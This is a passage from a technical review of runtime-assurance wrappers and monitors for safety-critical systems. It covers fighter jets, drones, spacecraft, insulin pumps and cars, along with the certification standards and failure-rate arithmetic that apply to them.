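They recommend taking the monitored properties from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe, because the requirements for individual programs are often wrong. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. The one in use calculated the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them.

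A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

False alarms need their own calculation, because the function may be working correctly when they occur. For a monitored system that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby give two bounds:

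- **Rate of missed dangers:** at most M₁ + F × P₁, where F is the function's rate of dangerous failures and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them.
- **Rate of false alarms:** at most M₂ + G × P₂, where P₂ is the probability that the monitor can raise false alarms at all, and G is the rate at which it raises them if it can.

M₁ and M₂ cover failures of anything the two sides share, such as a positioning receiver. Improving the monitor's code doesn't reduce them.

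A P₁ of one in 1,000 already lowers the risk from missed dangers considerably. P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million if a false alarm can do serious harm, unless testing shows that G is small. A false fuel warning on the A340 would only have sent the pilots to a checklist, so a higher P₂ would have been acceptable. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design on Flight 903.

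### What level must each part meet?

Aircraft certifiers assign each function a design assurance level (DAL), from A for the most critical to E for the least, and the level determines how rigorously developers must specify, review and test the function. They don't usually ask for a probability of imperfection.

Littlewood and Rushby explain the target of at most one occurrence of each catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten possible catastrophic failures each, and none of these 100 failures should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each may occur at most about once in a billion hours. Testing cannot confirm a rate this low, so regulators rely on the rigour of the development process.

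Fenn and colleagues explain that aviation guidance lets developers build a function to level C, even if its job requires level A, as long as its monitor meets level A. In a full wrapper, the fallback must also meet level A. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues report in *ASTM F3269* that ASTM's standard has the same rule, so every part of the wrapper must meet the level that the function's job requires. They belonged to the working group that revised the standard, and one of them works for the FAA.

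Littlewood and Rushby's bound shows why the function's own quality still matters. The table multiplies the function's rate of dangerous failures by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and leaves out anything the function and monitor share. The failure rates are illustrative and don't correspond to particular levels.

| The function fails dangerously once in | Accident rate if the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect | Accident rate if that chance is 1 in 10,000 |
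|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in a billion hours |

For the system to meet the target for catastrophic failures, the function can fail no more than once in 100,000 hours, even with the most favourable monitor that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. With that monitor, a network that fails once in 1,000 hours misses the target by a factor of 100.

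Developers may use a safeguard to justify lowering a function's assurance level only once. If an aircraft has two independent systems for the same task, and its designers have already used the second to justify lowering the first from level A to level C, they cannot then wrap the first system and lower the level of the function inside it again. Otherwise, developers could lower the level at each layer of the design until the function had no assurance at all.

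Fenn and colleagues doubt that a learned function can reach even level C, which still depends on written requirements. They also doubt that a level-A wrapper can detect all of the function's failures in all operating conditions, as it must.

Whether a monitor can detect every failure depends on the application. The drone's monitor checks whether each command would take the drone out of the recoverable set, which is the only failure that matters. A pedestrian-detection network fails whenever it misses a pedestrian, and no monitor described so far can detect every miss.

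### Must anyone assure the function inside?

ASTM differs from Brat and Pai's NASA recommendations on whether a wrapper excuses developers from assuring the function by traditional means. ASTM offers runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the usual method of showing in advance that each component is safe. Its standard covers functions that have not gone through the accepted aviation processes at all. Brat and Pai keep the assurance obligations on the function even when it has a wrapper.

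Nagarajan and colleagues give several reasons for ASTM's approach. Some functions are too complex or unpredictable to guarantee their behavior, and for others the guarantee would cost too much. Automotive components may have years of reliable service but lack the documents that aviation standards require. For some commercial products, the buyer cannot get the source code. If every function had to pass the traditional process, none of these could be used on an aircraft, however good the wrapper is.

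Difficult and expensive certification can reduce safety by keeping useful equipment out of service. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that learns during flight and keeps the aircraft within its safe limits. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the wrapper takes over, and the pilot is available as a second fallback. They argue that such equipment could make small private aircraft safer, but that without the wrapper it would be too difficult and expensive to certify.

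ASTM's approach also limits the conditions in which the function may operate. For each condition, designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, they must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. This partly addresses Fenn and colleagues' concern about undetected failures, since the function can run only where detection works. It helps less with perception, because it is hard to define the conditions in which a network will miss a pedestrian.

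Brat and Pai reply that developers must show that the whole system is safe, including the function inside the wrapper. Assuring the function provides a second layer of defence against unforeseen harmful interactions between the parts. They also cite ASTM's warning that designers should not use a wrapper to make up for a poorly designed function. They argue that without assurance objectives, there is no basis for judging whether a function is poorly designed.

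The calculations above support Brat and Pai on one point. Without evidence about the function, assessors must assume that it could fail at any time, so the whole safety claim depends on the monitor and the shared sensors. But their position creates a difficulty for machine learning, because developers who could meet the traditional obligations for a network would have much less need for a wrapper. Brat and Pai acknowledge that machine learning raises unsolved assurance problems, even with runtime assurance.

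A reasonable compromise would be to require evidence of how often the function fails, without requiring proof of how it works. If a network flies for 3,000 hours without issuing a dangerous command, engineers can be 95% confident that it issues fewer than one per 1,000 hours on average. Ten drones flying around the clock would log those hours in 12.5 days. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours would take them almost three and a half years.

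Requiring such evidence would slow upgrades, because developers would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the network. This removes part of the benefit ASTM claims for wrappers, but 12.5 days is a minor delay for a drone that flies over empty fields. For a passenger aircraft, even the test lasting several years would be adequate only if the monitor were extremely good.

Records of the wrapper's takeovers can also help engineers assess the complex function. ASTM's 2017 edition treated repeated takeovers in a single mission as a possible sign that the function was performing badly. If takeovers increase with a new version of the network, engineers could notice the problem before it causes an accident, although the count leaves out any failure that the monitor misses.

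### What regulators and standards accept

Following ASTM's standard doesn't by itself make an aircraft legal to fly. The 2017 edition described the standard as a means of compliance that developers and the aviation authority should agree to use, and the 2021 edition says it is expected to provide a way to accept functions that are hard to certify. Developers still have to persuade the authority that their wrapper suits the aircraft.

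Certifiers already accept monitors as an addition to well-developed software. Littlewood and Rushby cite a position paper in which certification experts from the Americas and Europe doubted that rigorous development alone could make complex flight software reliable enough. They recommended fault-tolerant designs, such as diverse and redundant implementations. Their position supports adding a monitor to software that has been through the traditional process much more than it supports replacing that process with a monitor.

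Aviation guidance for machine learning was still being developed when Fenn and colleagues wrote in 2023. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had outlined objectives, as had the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE in their joint project (ARP6983/ED-324). Fenn and colleagues describe these as candidate objectives that mostly concern the development process. They found no broadly accepted way to determine how often a learned component fails, or to show that it has reached a given level of assurance. The team on one project claimed to have calculated failure rates for an aviation application, but withheld important details of its method.

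The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that, across industries, many current safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and some prohibit certain uses of it. The organisations responsible for these standards are only beginning to document ways to reduce its risks.

The report contrasts a 5% error rate, considered excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with failure rates below one in a billion for critical systems. It concludes that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close that gap. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a rate per image and the second is a rate over time. A car may also get dozens of images of the same pedestrian, but the extra images help less than their number suggests, because whatever hides her in one often hides her in the next.

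According to the National Academies, added safeguards may not fully compensate when a learned model degrades or fails to recognise something. Perception networks also remain orders of magnitude too large to verify directly.

The car industry's rules let developers shift more of the assurance requirement from the function to its monitor than aviation's rules do. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electronic systems, has levels from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers can split a level-D requirement so that the monitor meets level D in full and the function needs only ordinary quality management, if they show that the two are sufficiently independent. Aviation's corresponding rule keeps the function at level C on aviation's own scale.

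ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, though, and a network can miss a pedestrian when nothing in the car has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities. In 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Even with these documents, it is still difficult in practice to build a pedestrian monitor that meets level D.

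## Which applications have been wrapped, and what do they have in common?

One wrapper, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has protected F-16 fighters from flying into the ground since late 2014. The unverified function it wraps is the pilot. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA developed it together.

Pilots crash undamaged fighters when they faint from high g-forces, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

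### A save in May 2016

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates the system's best-known save to 5 May 2016. A student pilot from an allied country fainted over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues report that it fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded twice, and his instructor radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

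The F-16 was losing at least 900 feet a second, so acting three and a half seconds later would have been too late. An alarm alone would also have failed, because nobody in the cockpit was conscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder on the stick himself.

### How late can the wrapper act?

The fallback is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* outlines how such a monitor decides when to begin the recovery. It measures the aircraft's motion and predicts the path a recovery would follow, allowing for uncertainty in that path. It then scans a stored terrain map around the path, simplifies the ground to a profile, and triggers the recovery when the path would otherwise come too close to that profile.

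An F-16 diving at 60 degrees and 400 knots (206 metres per second) loses 178 metres if rolling upright takes one second. About 1 g of the 5 g pull offsets gravity, and the other 4 g bend the flight path into an arc with a radius of 206² / (4 × 9.81) = 1,081 metres. Levelling out from a 60-degree dive along that arc loses half the radius in height, or 541 metres. By this rough calculation, the monitor has to act at least 720 metres (2,360 feet) above the ground, or 250 metres in a 30-degree dive.

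A crash on 4 April 2018 shows how quickly the chance to recover can pass. A pilot in the US Air Force's display team, the Thunderbirds, lost consciousness at the start of a steep descending half-loop. Air Combat Command's *180404 ACC Creech F16 Thunderbird AIB Narrative Report* puts the lowest safe recovery height at that dive angle at 2,300 feet, close to the estimate above. When the pilot stopped making deliberate control inputs, he was about 3,500 feet above the ground and falling at 640 feet a second. He passed the last safe height about two seconds later and pulled back on the stick five seconds after the inputs stopped, at 406 feet. The aircraft hit the ground a second later, just as the safety officer radioed him to recover.

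The flight data alone are not enough to determine whether Auto GCAS would have saved him, but they do show that a monitor that simply enforces a minimum height would be unsuitable. A monitor with a 1,000-foot limit would have interrupted the pilot less than a minute earlier, when he was deliberately flying at about 300 feet.

### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The developers ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision.

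The order makes sense for a wrapper around a competent human. Most of the time the pilot is awake and flying well, so an automatic 5 g pull based on bad data could cause the accident the system is meant to prevent. If the monitor detects a possible error in its position or terrain map, doing no harm means leaving the pilot in control.

A wrapper around a neural network, by contrast, would usually engage the fallback when the data is doubtful. But pulling up without knowing where the ground is doesn't guarantee safety either, so an aircraft without a pilot would need a second fallback for that case.

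Meeting the second requirement helps meet the third, because pilots can override Auto GCAS and would probably switch off a system that interrupted them needlessly, as one pilot told sources cited by Hobbs and colleagues. Acting at the last possible moment keeps nuisance interventions rare, since a pilot who is awake will nearly always have pulled up by then. But it also leaves little margin if the system's prediction is wrong.

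### What the record supports

Before the system entered service, testers flew an F-16 for 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some over the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. More than 600 US Air Force F-16s have since carried it, and the F-35 received it in 2019.

Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved by Auto GCAS, which prevents collisions with the ground. The head of its Israeli arm said those figures were a minimum when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026)). The US Navy will also start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

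These counts come from the manufacturer, but a save is hard to invent when the aircraft records its own flight path. The counts don't include the times the system should have acted and didn't. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. Even if the 12 saves were 12 successes in a row, they would support only a success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. Supporting 98% would take 149 successes in a row. The test recoveries add a lot of evidence that the manoeuvre works, though test pilots staged them.

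Aircraft without Auto GCAS have continued to crash. Taiwan asked for the system after an F-16 flew into a mountain in 2018, and lost two more pilots in 2020 and 2022 after they fainted. On 6 January 2026, another of its F-16s crashed into the sea. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) attributes the delay to the flight controls. Auto GCAS needs digital ones, and Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue ones, so Lockheed Martin had to develop a hybrid flight computer that nobody had built before. Taiwan's defence minister said that installation should start by the end of 2026 and finish a year later.

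Taiwan has a hardware version of the problem in the fifth section, where an old control program had no good place for a monitor. On an F-16 with digital controls, the stick sends electronic signals to a computer, where Auto GCAS can replace them.

Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that people should not blame the January crash on the aircraft's lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system takes its data from the mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed. Auto GCAS also relies on satellite positioning and the terrain database, according to AFRL. A pilot fainting affects none of these, but a navigation fault in cloud is more dangerous because it can disorient the pilot and give the monitor wrong data at the same time.

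### Fencing in a drone

NASA's Safeguard applies the same approach to geofences. It is a small device that a drone carries alongside its autopilot, with its own processor and positioning system. Operators load the areas where the drone must stay and those it must avoid. If the drone approaches a boundary, Safeguard sends a warning that the autopilot can respond to. If the drone keeps going, Safeguard can cut power to the motors.

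The autopilot is the unverified function, and Safeguard needs no information from it. Safeguard's check is geometric, and NASA researchers have analysed it with formal methods. They have also flown Safeguard on several drones, but test flights are much weaker evidence than a decade of service.

Safeguard's fallback of cutting the drone's power is crude, and the distance it needs inside the fence depends on height. A drone flying at 12 metres per second that loses power 50 metres up takes about 3.2 seconds to fall and travels another 38 metres horizontally, ignoring air resistance. Safeguard therefore has to cut the power at least that far inside the fence. At the same speed and a height of 10 metres, 17 metres is enough.

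A falling drone stays inside the fence but may hit someone there, so the argument works for a fenced field with nobody in it but not for a park.

### Several monitors under one arbiter

Ground avoidance and a geofence can require conflicting maneuvers. The aircraft in the second section, for example, crossed a geofence to avoid the ground. NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) puts several monitors under one arbiter, which its developers call the "moral compass".

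Hook and Skoog describe separate monitors for ground collisions, other aircraft, geofences and forced landings. When a monitor detects a danger, it requests a manoeuvre and reports how serious the consequences would be if the aircraft did nothing. An arbiter selects the request from the monitor that reports the most serious consequences. Its rules determine when safety takes priority over the mission, and when human life takes priority over the aircraft.

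An aircraft's engine might fail near the edge of its permitted area, when the land inside the boundary is a housing estate and the only open ground within gliding distance is an empty field outside it. A geofence monitor working alone would turn the aircraft back towards the houses, but the arbiter would allow the boundary violation and send the aircraft to the field.

Like Desai and colleagues, Hook and Skoog prefer several small monitors to a single large one, partly because one fault is less likely to disable them all. They also let the monitors use the aircraft's existing commercial autopilot. Each monitor only requests a manoeuvre, and separate software translates the request into commands. The design has a second switch for when the data become unreliable, so that the monitors can still work in an emergency.

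The work on EVAA led directly to an ASTM standard. After the FAA heard about EVAA, ASTM set up a working group to write up the concept, and published the first edition in October 2017. For further tests, NASA chose the HQ-90, an unmanned aircraft with a 4.5-metre wingspan and 12-hour endurance, and gave EVAA its own processor.

EVAA ranks dangers to select which limit to break when it can't keep them all. This doesn't satisfy the theorem from the second section, which requires one recoverable set in which the aircraft never breaks any limit. The arbiter also needs data on where people are, and a map that shows housing estates won't show a crowd at a football match in a normally empty field.

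### Learned pilots in a real fighter

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to run experimental flight software. Neural networks first flew it in December 2022, under a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In September 2023, they flew it in practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

Runtime assurance is meant to make unverified software like this usable. Published accounts describe two protections. The aircraft has preset limits, known as safety trips, on quantities such as acceleration and attitude. If the experimental software takes the aircraft past one of these limits, the aircraft disconnects the software and returns to its normal flight controls. Two safety pilots on board can also switch the software off, and DARPA said in April 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights.

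DARPA reported 21 test flights, and the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between flights. Under the traditional process, each change would have required months of new verification, so the flights illustrate the upgrade benefit that ASTM claims for wrappers.

The limits protect the aircraft from its own software, but protecting it from the other aircraft is harder. According to DARPA, the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their head-on closing speed, they would have covered the distance in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot almost no time to react. The networks had to follow the same separation rules as human pilots in training, but public accounts don't give enough detail to tell how much of that separation a verified monitor enforced and how much depended on the networks' training.

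### Spacecraft in the laboratory and in orbit

A spacecraft often has to keep an antenna or a camera pointed within a certain angle of a target. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (2022), Abate, Mote and colleagues tested a wrapper for this task on a laboratory platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A person with a joystick gave the commands, some of them unsafe, and the wrapper overrode them when necessary.

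The check is short because Abate and colleagues describe the pointing direction with two numbers, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that are both zero when the craft points straight at the target. The pointing error θ satisfies ρ₁² + ρ₂² = tan²(θ/2), so for a limit of 30 degrees, the monitor only has to confirm that ρ₁² + ρ₂² is at most 0.072.

The wrapper looks ahead by calculating boxes of reachable states, as Llanes and colleagues did for their drones. It passes a command only if every box satisfies the pointing limit and the last one lies inside a small region already proved safe. Because the person's future commands are unknown, the calculation treats the joystick as fixed for the short period before the fallback would take over.

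Checking a whole box takes little more work than checking a point. If ρ₁ lies between 0.10 and 0.20 and ρ₂ between 0.05 and 0.15, the worst case is the corner where both are largest. The sum there is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625, which corresponds to an error of 28 degrees, so the box passes. The complete calculation took about 1 millisecond, and the platform updated its commands ten times a second.

The experiment is evidence that the calculations run fast enough on real hardware with real disturbances. But a laboratory can't reproduce years of radiation damage or actuator wear, and a pointing error is less serious than a collision.

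Most research on docking wrappers for modern controllers is still in simulation, including Dunlap and colleagues' comparison from the sixth section. But an older cargo craft, the European Space Agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle, used the same pattern in orbit. It docked with the International Space Station on all five of its missions between 2008 and 2014. A separate computer monitored the approach and could command the craft to back away, whatever the main computers were doing. Before the first docking, the agency triggered this escape manoeuvre in orbit to prove that it worked.

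The craft's main software was conventional and rigorously developed. Its five dockings therefore support the fallback and the separate monitor, but they are no evidence that the monitor could have contained a badly behaved learned controller.

### Insulin that can't be taken back

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much insulin can make them lose consciousness or die. Automated pumps adjust the dose every few minutes using a glucose sensor under the skin. A wrapper can limit each dose and stop the pump if glucose is low or falling.

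Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and their glucose should never drop below 70. The sensor reads 180, and 1.5 units from earlier doses have not yet taken effect. Those will lower the reading to 105, so the wrapper can allow at most (105 − 70) / 50 = 0.7 more units. This calculation is as simple as the drone's braking check and defines a recoverable set in the same way.

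The numbers in it are much less certain. Exercise can make insulin work better. If each unit lowered glucose by 60 instead of 50, the same 2.2 units would take the person down to 48, which is dangerously low. The wrapper could then stop the pump, but that would only prevent further harm, because the insulin already in the body would keep working for hours. A car's brakes, by contrast, reduce its current speed. The wrapper can't leave the pump off indefinitely either, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin becomes seriously ill.

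Medicine has evidence from controlled trials, which the vehicles lack. In 2013, Richard Bergenstal and colleagues published a three-month trial, involving 247 people, of a pump that stopped for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell below a threshold. Those with the feature had 1.5 episodes of low glucose a week at night, compared with 2.2 for those without it. All four severe episodes occurred in the group without it. Both groups used the same kind of pump and sensor, so the trial isolated the effect of the wrapper. The reduction of about a third in nighttime episodes is what one would expect from a fallback that works but acts slowly.

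Later systems also increase the dose automatically. Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month trial of one such system in 2019, in which 112 people used the system and 56 used a sensor and an ordinary pump. The share of time that glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and stayed at 59% in the other group. Nobody in the trial had a severe episode of low glucose, but one person using the system had a dangerous lack of insulin after a pump failure.

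Most of these systems use conventional algorithms. In a 2024 trial at a hotel, 15 adults spent 20 hours using a neural network that imitated a conventional dosing algorithm and another 20 hours using the algorithm itself. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the algorithm. The result is encouraging, but a problem that affects one person in a thousand would almost certainly not appear in a trial of 15.

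### Cars that check their own plans

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, reduces part of safe driving to formulas. The best known gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the reaction time. The formula assumes that the car behind accelerates at a until it reacts and then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

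Such a check can be used with any planner, including a neural network, and the fallback is to brake. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. A car that follows them all should never cause a crash, as long as everyone else stays within the assumed limits. It can still be involved in a crash, for instance if another driver hits it from behind.

The arithmetic is as easy to verify as anything in aviation, but the inputs are harder to verify because v is the only one the car measures about itself. The distance and speed of the car in front come from perception, and b depends on the road surface. If a wet road reduces b from 4 to 3, the required distance rises to almost 59 metres.

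Driving companies have recently described similar layers in their own products. What follows is what they say about themselves:

- **Waymo** wrote in December 2025 that a validation layer on board its cars verifies the trajectories its learned model generates.
- **NVIDIA** said in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end network with a second, classical set of driving software that provides safety guardrails. The system assists a driver, who has to keep watching the road.
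- **Mobileye** said the same month that a language-based model advises its planner in complex scenes but stays outside the safety-critical loop. Its design for driverless cars also has two perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar.

None of these descriptions includes how often the layer misses a danger or intervenes unnecessarily. They also don't specify how much the layer depends on the perception it's supposed to guard against. Mobileye addresses this dependence directly with a second perception system, but its argument that two such systems multiply each other's reliability assumes that they fail independently.

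Waymo has by far the largest driving record. It reports about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. That figure covers the whole car, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction comes from the checking layer. The fallback is also less well established than an aircraft's, as was clear when robotaxis stood still during San Francisco's blackout.

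### The cases side by side

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence above. They apply to each system as its developers operate it, so a drone that passes when flown over an empty field might fail when flown over a street.

| Case | Checkable output | Trustworthy measurements | Partition | Safe fallback | Separate failures | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Yes | Yes, with satellite positioning and an accurate map | Yes, on digital flight controls | Yes | Mostly; a navigation fault can affect pilot and monitor | Over a decade of service |
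| Safeguard | Yes | Yes | Yes, a separate device | Only over empty ground | Mostly | Test flights |
| EVAA | Yes for each monitor, less clear for the arbiter | Mostly | Yes, by design | Depends on the danger | Mostly | Design and test aircraft |
| X-62A | Yes for the aircraft's own limits | Yes for those limits | Partly public | Yes, with safety pilots | Partly public | 21 test flights |
| Spacecraft pointing | Yes | Yes in the laboratory | Not the subject of the test | Yes | Not the subject of the test | Laboratory test |
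| Automated Transfer Vehicle | Yes | Yes | Yes, a separate computer | Yes | Mostly | Five dockings and one test of the fallback |
| Insulin pumps | Yes, but the limit varies from hour to hour | Partly | Varies | Yes, but slow and temporary | No, if both sides use one glucose sensor | Randomised trials |
| Cars | Yes for distances | Not for everything that matters | Company claims | Depends on the traffic | Unclear | Company claims about the layers |

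In the best-supported cases, an instrument can measure the danger without recognising objects. For example, a satellite receiver and a map can give an aircraft's height above a mountain without software that identifies mountains. Similarly, the conventional monitors in Collins Aerospace's taxiing demonstration measure the distance from the centreline.

What the system must avoid also tends to stay still or move predictably. Mountains and geofences don't move, and a space station follows a known orbit. In traffic and dogfights, the monitor has to rely on assumptions about what others will do, and the evidence that the wrapper keeps the system safe is weaker.

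People used the fallbacks in these applications long before anyone automated the decision to trigger them. Pilots pulled out of dives, spacecraft backed away from their targets, and doctors withheld insulin. Engineers only had to determine when the fallback should begin, and they could test an action that people already understood. Car companies have no equally dependable fallback, because stopping and pulling over can both cause harm.

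The wrappers with long records also haven't had to contain a learned function that often produces dangerous commands. Such a function would cause more accidents behind the same wrapper. Auto GCAS has made about one save a year. If 600 F-16s each flew 250 hours a year under a network that issued a command that would crash the aircraft once every 1,000 hours, Auto GCAS would have to make 150 saves a year. At AFRL's claimed success rate of 98%, three aircraft would crash every year.

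## Which applications resist wrapping, and what can be done instead?

The best-supported wrappers require dangers that can be measured and predicted, and a familiar fallback. Many applications lack one or both. Earlier sections covered systems whose danger lies in what they perceive, systems that can't stop safely, and software that engineers can't split. The table lists other kinds.

| Kind of system | Example | Condition it fails |
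|---|---|---|
| Judgements with no simple test | Choosing a drug for a patient | Checkable output |
| Harm that builds up over time | A car that wastes fuel it will need later | Checkable output, because a single step reveals too little |
| Many interacting agents | Drones from different operators in the same airspace | Safe fallback, because its safety depends on what the others do |
| Network control | A phone network with separate controllers for energy and capacity | Checkable output and safe fallback |
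| Very small machines | A drone that fits in a hand | Partition |
| Planners built on language models | A robot that takes orders in plain English | Checkable output, and separate failures if a second language model does the checking |

### Judgements with no simple test

Suppose a hospital uses a learned system to choose drugs for infections. A short monitoring program can check the dose against the patient's weight and the drug against the patient's recorded allergies. If the limit is 15 milligrams per kilogram, the monitor rejects any dose above 1,050 milligrams for a 70-kilogram patient.

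But the wrong drug at a permitted dose passes both checks. The monitor would have to diagnose the patient to test the choice of drug. Even the outcome may not show whether the choice was right, since some patients get worse on the right drug and others recover on the wrong one. Withholding treatment can also kill, so there is no obviously safe fallback.

Medical imaging has the same problem. The National Academies mention systems that predict a tumour's location, surface shape and volume. A monitor could check that the predicted volume matches the predicted shape, but the two can match even if there is no tumour.

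A system's judgements can be easier to use safely if it reports several possibilities. A method called conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%. For example, if a system diagnoses infections, the hospital can give a drug that treats every infection in the set, or leave the decision to a doctor if no single drug does.

At 99%, the set would miss the right infection in about ten of every 1,000 patients. That figure holds only if the patients resemble those used to calibrate the system. Engineers still have no general method for calibrating more complex predictions, such as a tumour's shape, according to the National Academies.

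### When every step passes and the mission fails

A driverless car can stay in its lane, keep its distance and still run out of fuel before its last stop. A wrapper that checks only for collisions would not intervene. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a wrapper that also checks whether the car can still complete its mission.

A mission in the motorway simulator consists of checkpoints to visit, a goal to reach, areas to avoid and a limited budget. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It rejects the command if any predicted state breaks a driving limit or makes the rest of the mission impossible. The fallback then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

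Tsai and Hariri deliberately inserted faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered restricted areas or used up the budget. They ran each design 108 times.

| Design | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex wrapper that checks only driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Monitor that checks the mission rules at the current moment | 44% | 41% | 29% |
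| Wrapper that predicts driving safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The monitor that checked only the current moment detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it often intervened too late. The predictive wrapper completed 52% of missions when it looked one step ahead, 72% with four steps and 73% with eight. With four steps, it rejected 8% of acceptable commands in runs without inserted faults.

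The benefit was at least as large with a learned controller. In 36 runs, a neural network completed 28% of missions on its own and 75% with the predictive wrapper.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs in which the wrapper failed. The fallback took over in all of them but did not prevent the failure. They mainly blame the fallback's limited ability to recover, which makes sense because slowing down doesn't take a car back to a checkpoint it has missed. However, driving safety, which the wrapper was also supposed to protect, failed in 24 of the 30 runs, so better mission planning alone would not fix the wrapper.

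Engineers can prevent some slow harms by adding a running total to the state the monitor checks. Phan, Yang and colleagues do this for a small rover's battery in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). They prove that driving back to the last power station takes no more energy than the rover has used since leaving it. The rover therefore has to turn back before the energy it has used exceeds the energy it has left.

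Suppose it leaves the station with 100 watt-hours and can use at most 2 between checks. After using 48, it may continue, because at the next check it will have used at most 50 and have at least 50 left. After using 49, it must turn back.

The proof covers only the rover's verified navigation, since an unverified navigator might choose a much longer way back. When the mission planner switches to its fallback, the navigator therefore has to switch too. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching and use it to prove that the rover never runs out of power or hits a stationary obstacle. Because one module's safety can depend on another in this way, wrapping each module separately may not be enough to protect the whole machine.

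This method requires a known quantity to add up, such as fuel, battery charge or radiation dose. If a drug has a harmful effect that nobody has discovered, the monitor has no total to check, and by the time the harm appears it may be too late for any fallback to work.

### Agents that are safe alone

During San Francisco's blackout, each stationary robotaxi met its own safety standards, but together they blocked the streets. A wrapper for a group has to cover the interactions between its members, preferably without a central computer that controls them all.

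Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give every agent its own monitor and fallback. Each monitor uses only the positions and speeds of the agent and its neighbours. To prevent collisions, every pair of agents must keep enough distance to brake:

d ≥ d_min + (Δv)² / 4a

Here d_min is the smallest allowed distance, Δv is the speed at which the two approach each other, and a is the maximum deceleration of each. Because both brake, their approach speed falls at a rate of 2a.

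In one simulation, d_min is 2, a is 5 and the top speed is 2.5. Two agents flying straight at each other at top speed close at 5, so they need a distance of 2 + 25/20 = 3.25. They can close another 0.5 between checks, which are a tenth of a second apart, bringing the total to 3.75. The agents sense neighbours up to 4 units away, so they have just enough warning.

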